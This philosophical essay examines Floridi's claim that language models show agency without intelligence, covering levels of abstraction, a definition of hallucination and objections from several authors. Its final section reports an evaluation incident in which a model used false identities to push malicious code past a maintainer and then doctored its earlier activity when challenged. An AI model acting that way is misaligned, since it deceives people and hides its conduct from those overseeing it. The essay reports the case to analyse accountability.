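In 2025 Floridi published a paper on the multiple realisability of agency, the idea that very different kinds of thing can be agents. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, reports that Floridi introduced the terms "Artificial Agency" and "Artificial Social Agency" for a kind of agency distinct from the purposefulness of living things, the determinism of mechanisms, and human intentionality. Campedelli associates Artificial Agency with solving complex, specialised tasks very quickly, operating on a massive scale, and sometimes pursuing aims that conflict with human ones.

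None of these features is among the 2004 criteria. Speed and scale affect how much harm a program can do, but a very fast calculator isn't an agent. The contrast with mechanisms is also weaker than it sounds, because a language model looks like a partly random mechanism to anyone who can see its workings.

The three criteria are still in use, but as a scale. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the view as a spectrum that begins with interactivity and adds autonomy and adaptability in its more sophisticated forms. Campedelli credits the spectrum to Floridi and Sanders's 2004 paper, although in that paper each criterion is either met or not, and an agent must meet all three. On a spectrum, a postbox would be an agent to a very slight degree. A spectrum avoids a sharp boundary between thermostats and mail filters, but it leaves unclear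 how much agency something needs before it can be a *moral* agent.

Floridi has kept to the main thesis. The Spanish edition of his 2025 Italian book is titled *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence"; Floridi, 2026). According to the abstract of his lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* (Moritz College of Law), AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". A piece featuring Floridi in Public Seminar (2025) compares talk of AI "understanding" to seeing faces in clouds and calls it a new form of animism.

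### What a model has no contact with

The most careful version of the thesis is in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), which does state its level of abstraction. That level includes people, texts and claims about the world, but leaves out the neurons and the statistics.

The paper compares two routes from a question to an answer. On the human route, a person in situation h, with certain knowledge and something to find out, consults reliable texts and interprets them. An idealised person could draw a set of claims from them, P_human(h). On the other route, the person writes a prompt, a trained model produces some output, and the person interprets it as a set of claims, P_AI(h). The model avoids hallucination in that situation if

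P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Everything the person takes from the output must be something an ideal reader could have taken from the texts. Suppose two people type "What is the population of Cambridge?", one meaning the English city and the other the city in Massachusetts. The answer "about 146,000" is sound for the first person but not the second, while "more than 100,000" is sound for both. The safe answers to an ambiguous prompt are those that belong to P_human for every situation that could have produced the prompt.

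Soundness differs from truth. If the reliable texts share an error, a model that repeats it is sound but wrong. A lucky guess may be true and still count as a hallucination. A model whose output contains no claims is always sound, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Soundness therefore measures a kind of safety and doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

The human side of the diagram has one arrow that the model's side lacks, experience, which runs directly from a person's situation to the world. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models get around the "symbol grounding problem", the problem of how symbols acquire meaning, without solving it. The models use texts whose words people have already connected with things. This gives "without intelligence" a more definite meaning, which is that the models have no contact of their own with what the words are about. This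 lack of contact is a better basis for the thesis than the list of mistakes, because it doesn't depend on the models continuing to make them.

### One model at four levels

Floridi checked Menace against the three criteria level by level, but neither the 2023 editorial nor the 2025 diagram includes such a check for a language model. The verdicts below extend his treatment of Menace to a language model and are not his own.

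A model's weights, θ, are the numbers that training has set, often billions of them. Its context, c, is the text it has in view, such as its instructions, the earlier messages and any notes from a stored memory. When a new message, m, arrives, a fixed procedure, F, gives each possible reply a probability:

probability of a reply = F(θ, c, m)

The message and the reply then become part of c. In ordinary use, θ stays the same.

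Suppose a delivery firm uses a language model to sort complaints. On Monday the model marks "My parcel is late" as routine. A manager explains that some parcels contain medicine and that the model should treat lateness as serious. On Tuesday, in the same session, it marks an identical complaint as urgent.

| Level | What an observer sees | Adaptable | Agent, if it only answers messages | Agent, if it keeps working by itself |
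|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | one message and the reply | no | no | no |
| Long session, or several with a memory | many messages and replies, each taken separately, but not the context | yes | no | yes |
| Weights and context | the same, with θ, c and F | no | no | no |
| Successive versions | replies before and after each retraining, but not the training procedure | yes | no | yes, with doubts |

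The model is interactive at all four levels. An observer of one exchange sees the model mark the late parcel as routine and cannot tell whether it would ever do otherwise. Over the session, the model answers the same complaint differently because of what the manager said, so an interaction has changed the rule. Campedelli describes this as behavioural adaptation without learning in the model's parameters. At the third level, the observer sees that F and θ are the same on both days and only c has grown, so the change of rule becomes a change of state, as it did when Floridi opened Menace's boxes.

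A user can remove a model's adaptability more easily than Menace's, because much of the context is already on the screen. If the manager scrolls up and treats the whole conversation as the model's state, Tuesday's reply follows from a fixed rule applied to a longer text. Notes in a hidden memory are more like Menace's closed boxes. Without a memory, the adaptation ends with the session, so if the manager opens a new one on Wednesday, late parcels are routine again.

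At the fourth level, the change is in θ. If the developer trains the next version on users' corrections, including the manager's, and the new version marks late parcels as urgent from the start, then interactions have changed the rule for every user. This seems to be the kind of learning Floridi had in mind in 2023, when he cited reinforcement learning and remarked that language models "keep learning" and so lose most of their errors. But no single version needs to have learnt anything while people were using it. One could also regard the new version as a replacement for the old one and say that the developer, not the model, adapted.

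An observer who knew the training procedure could make adaptability vanish again by counting θ as part of the state. This would work only while the procedure stayed the same. Developers also change the procedure, and no fixed rule covers those decisions. Adaptability is therefore most durable at the fourth level, but there it belongs largely to the firm.

The last two columns of the table differ because of autonomy. A model that only answers messages waits for its user, as Menace waits for its opponent. Many AI agents consist of a model in a loop, in which a surrounding program keeps calling the model, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results until the task is finished. Such a system may still be revising its plan hours after the original request, without any new message. This is autonomy by Floridi's criterion, though a washing machine halfway through its cycle also meets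 it. The agent's autonomy is more doubtful at the fourth level, because the developer decides when to retrain the model.

A single request to such a system may also set off thousands of exchanges with files and websites. Even an observer who followed only that task could see the system change how it behaves, so it would belong in the second row rather than the first.

The choice of level also affects how many agents there are. A thousand people can use the same weights at once, each with a different context. At the second level there are up to a thousand agents, and closing a session removes one of them. At the fourth level there is one agent, and only retraining or withdrawing the model affects it.

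### How much the user contributes

In a 2023 paper for a workshop of the Swedish AI Society, Van Lier argued that language models are not an example of agency without intelligence, because they don't act alone. A model needs a user to prompt it and to judge whether the result makes sense. The user and model therefore produce the text together, with the user in charge, so the agent is the pair, which includes an intelligent user.

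Floridi could reply that a guide dog and its owner cross the road together without the dog learning what the owner knows. But Floridi's later work gives some support to van Lier's objection. In the diagram he drew up with Jia and Tohmé, the model's route begins with a person who writes the prompt and ends with a person who interprets the output. Without that interpretation, the output makes no claims, so it can't be a successful answer.

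The objection is weaker for a model in a loop. When an agent books a flight, the ticket exists whether or not anybody interprets the agent's messages. The traveller still chose the destination, but a person who books a flight on someone else's instructions is also an agent. Van Lier anticipated this difficulty in her discussion of self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments and controls the robots that perform them. Such a laboratory works independently, but its training and equipment tightly limit what it can do, so one could also describe it as automation at a higher level, and she leaves the choice open.

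She also complains that Floridi's definition makes an earthquake an agent, but it does so only before he adds the three criteria.

Wong (2025) objects that writers such as Floridi (2023) assume that artificial systems can act, and never ask whether or how artificial agency is possible. This is fairer to the 2023 editorial, which refers to the 2004 paper but does not apply its criteria, than to the 2004 paper itself, which contains an argument that Wong would have to answer. Part of the disagreement arises because AI researchers and philosophers use "agent" differently. In the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) writes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, which is in tension with how philosophers use the term. Floridi's "agency without intelligence" is much closer to the researchers' use.

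Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reject even the thin claim that current language models are agents. As Fourie explains, they judge agency by three conditions from the study of living things. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, so that its boundary doesn't depend on an observer. Its norms must come from what it needs to continue existing, and it must actively regulate its exchanges with its environment.

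The first condition contradicts Floridi's method, in which somebody always chooses the description. It also raises a real problem for language models, because it is unclear whether the agent is the weights, one session, or the whole loop of model and tools. The second condition is harder to defend as a requirement for *moral* agency. A company's standards of honesty don't come from what it needs to survive, and often make survival harder.

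Dung's graded account suits these systems better than a yes-or-no test. In a chat window, a model has little direct effect on the world. If the same model runs in a loop with access to a bank account, the system scores higher for direct effect, and probably also for autonomy and long-term planning, though people can still disagree about whether it acts for reasons. The system also keeps this profile when someone reads the model's context. For Floridi's purposes, however, Dung's account lacks a point on the scale at which a system becomes accountable.

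Timaite and Castelle warn that companies may gain by presenting their models as agents. This warning applies only to the first half of Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence". A company advertising its product as brilliant won't like the second half, but a company in court could find the whole phrase useful, because it suggests that the product acted by itself and that nobody should have expected it to understand what it was doing.

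### What mathematics and long tasks can test

In 2023 Floridi cited trouble with simple mathematics as a limitation of language models, and mentioned that ChatGPT could pass such questions to Wolfram Alpha, a separate program. By 2026 language models could do much harder mathematics than anything on his list. The old failures therefore no longer support step 2, but it is less clear whether the new successes count against it.

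Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, remarks that whether language models have agency without intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, plants may have some, as the botanist Stefano Mancuso has argued in popular books, and language models certainly do. On this definition, nobody has separated successful action from intelligence, because the two are much the same thing. If intelligence also requires understanding or reasoning, solving a problem doesn't prove that a system is intelligent.

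Suppose a model proves a theorem that nobody has proved before, and a proof checker, a program that tests each step against the rules of logic, accepts the proof. The model can't have copied the proof, since none existed, and it is unlikely to have guessed hundreds of valid steps in a row. The proof is about as good as evidence of problem-solving gets, and it is also evidence of reasoning, if reasoning means finding steps that lead validly from what is known to what is wanted. Floridi denies that AI systems do any "genuine" reasoning, so he presumably means something more, such as grasping *why* the steps are valid. There is a case for requiring more, because the checker also recognizes valid steps, and few people would say it understands the theorem. But people admire mathematicians for finding proofs, which the checker doesn't do.

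The new proof also raises a problem for Floridi and colleagues' definition of hallucination, under which the theorem counts as a hallucination unless an idealised person could draw it from existing texts. If that person only reads and interprets, they couldn't draw the theorem from the texts, so a correct proof is a hallucination. If they can also work out whatever follows from the texts, they could reach the theorem, but then the benchmark is a mathematician better than any living one. It would be strange to say that a model had matched this standard and that doing so had no bearing on its intelligence.

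Mathematics is a poor test of a model's contact with the world, however. A theorem about prime numbers isn't about anything a person could see or touch, so a model is at no special disadvantage there. Long tasks are a better test. A model in a loop might write a program, run it, read an error message, change one line and run it again. People worded the message, but which message appears depends on what the program did, which no person had to find out first.

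In the 2025 diagram, the model receives prompts from people and has learnt from texts by people, so all its contact with the world is second-hand. An agent that tests its own programs needs another arrow, from the world to the context. The error message it receives is only more text, as Floridi and colleagues could object, but what reaches a person's brain from the eye is only electrical activity, so being encoded can't disqualify the message as contact with the world. A thermostat also receives readings from the world, and nobody thinks that it understands heat. The long task weakens the claim that everything a model has to go on comes through people, but it doesn't show that the model understands what it reads.

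None of this evidence bears on whether a model is conscious. Floridi already credits these systems with solving problems and shaping outcomes, so it is unclear what performance he would accept as evidence against his thesis. If no performance would count, the thesis is partly a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence". The claim about grounding is more open to argument, which makes it more interesting.

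A model could count as a moral agent under the 2004 theory whether or not it is intelligent. Intelligence matters more to the claim that a program is accountable but not responsible, because that claim depends on whether the program has intentional states.

### A model that tried to deceive a reviewer

Fourie describes a case from 2026 in which those states matter. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models for dangerous abilities, was testing the cyber-security skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In pursuit of its assigned goal, the model used false identities to try to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that models can adopt intermediate goals that nobody programmed.

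If the model counts as an agent at the level of a long session, Floridi would call it accountable for the attempted deception but not responsible. Calling it accountable identifies the model's conduct as the source, and so shows where to intervene. To choose between ending one session and retraining every copy, people would still need to know whether the behaviour came from that particular context or from the weights. The testers already knew which model they were testing, so calling it accountable adds little to their finding.

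The claim that the model is not responsible is stronger and harder to justify. When a person hides what he has done, a court may take it as a sign that he knew it was wrong. Anyone who does not draw the same conclusion about the model needs a reason. Floridi's would be that the model understands nothing, so the concealment was a pattern of text that served its goal and not an admission of guilt. He may well be right, but the verdict on responsibility then depends on step 2 of the 2023 argument, which long tasks of this kind have made less secure.

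Floridi holds makers to a special responsibility, but "accountable but not responsible" describes only the model's position and does not settle which people should answer for it. Fourie says that in other incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported themselves, nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions to the company as a whole or to the developers who set up the tests.

Fourie approaches the problem through law. He classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system is an individual moral agent, but leaves open the possibility that one could be an individual *legal* agent, because an action can have legal consequences even if whoever performed it is not a moral agent. This is nearly the reverse of the position of Floridi, who gives the machine moral agency but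 exempts it from blame.

The precedent is the corporation, which can own property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit. A language model owns nothing, so if a court ordered one to pay for damage caused by a successful deception, somebody would first have to give it money or insure it. The obvious candidate is the firm that built it.
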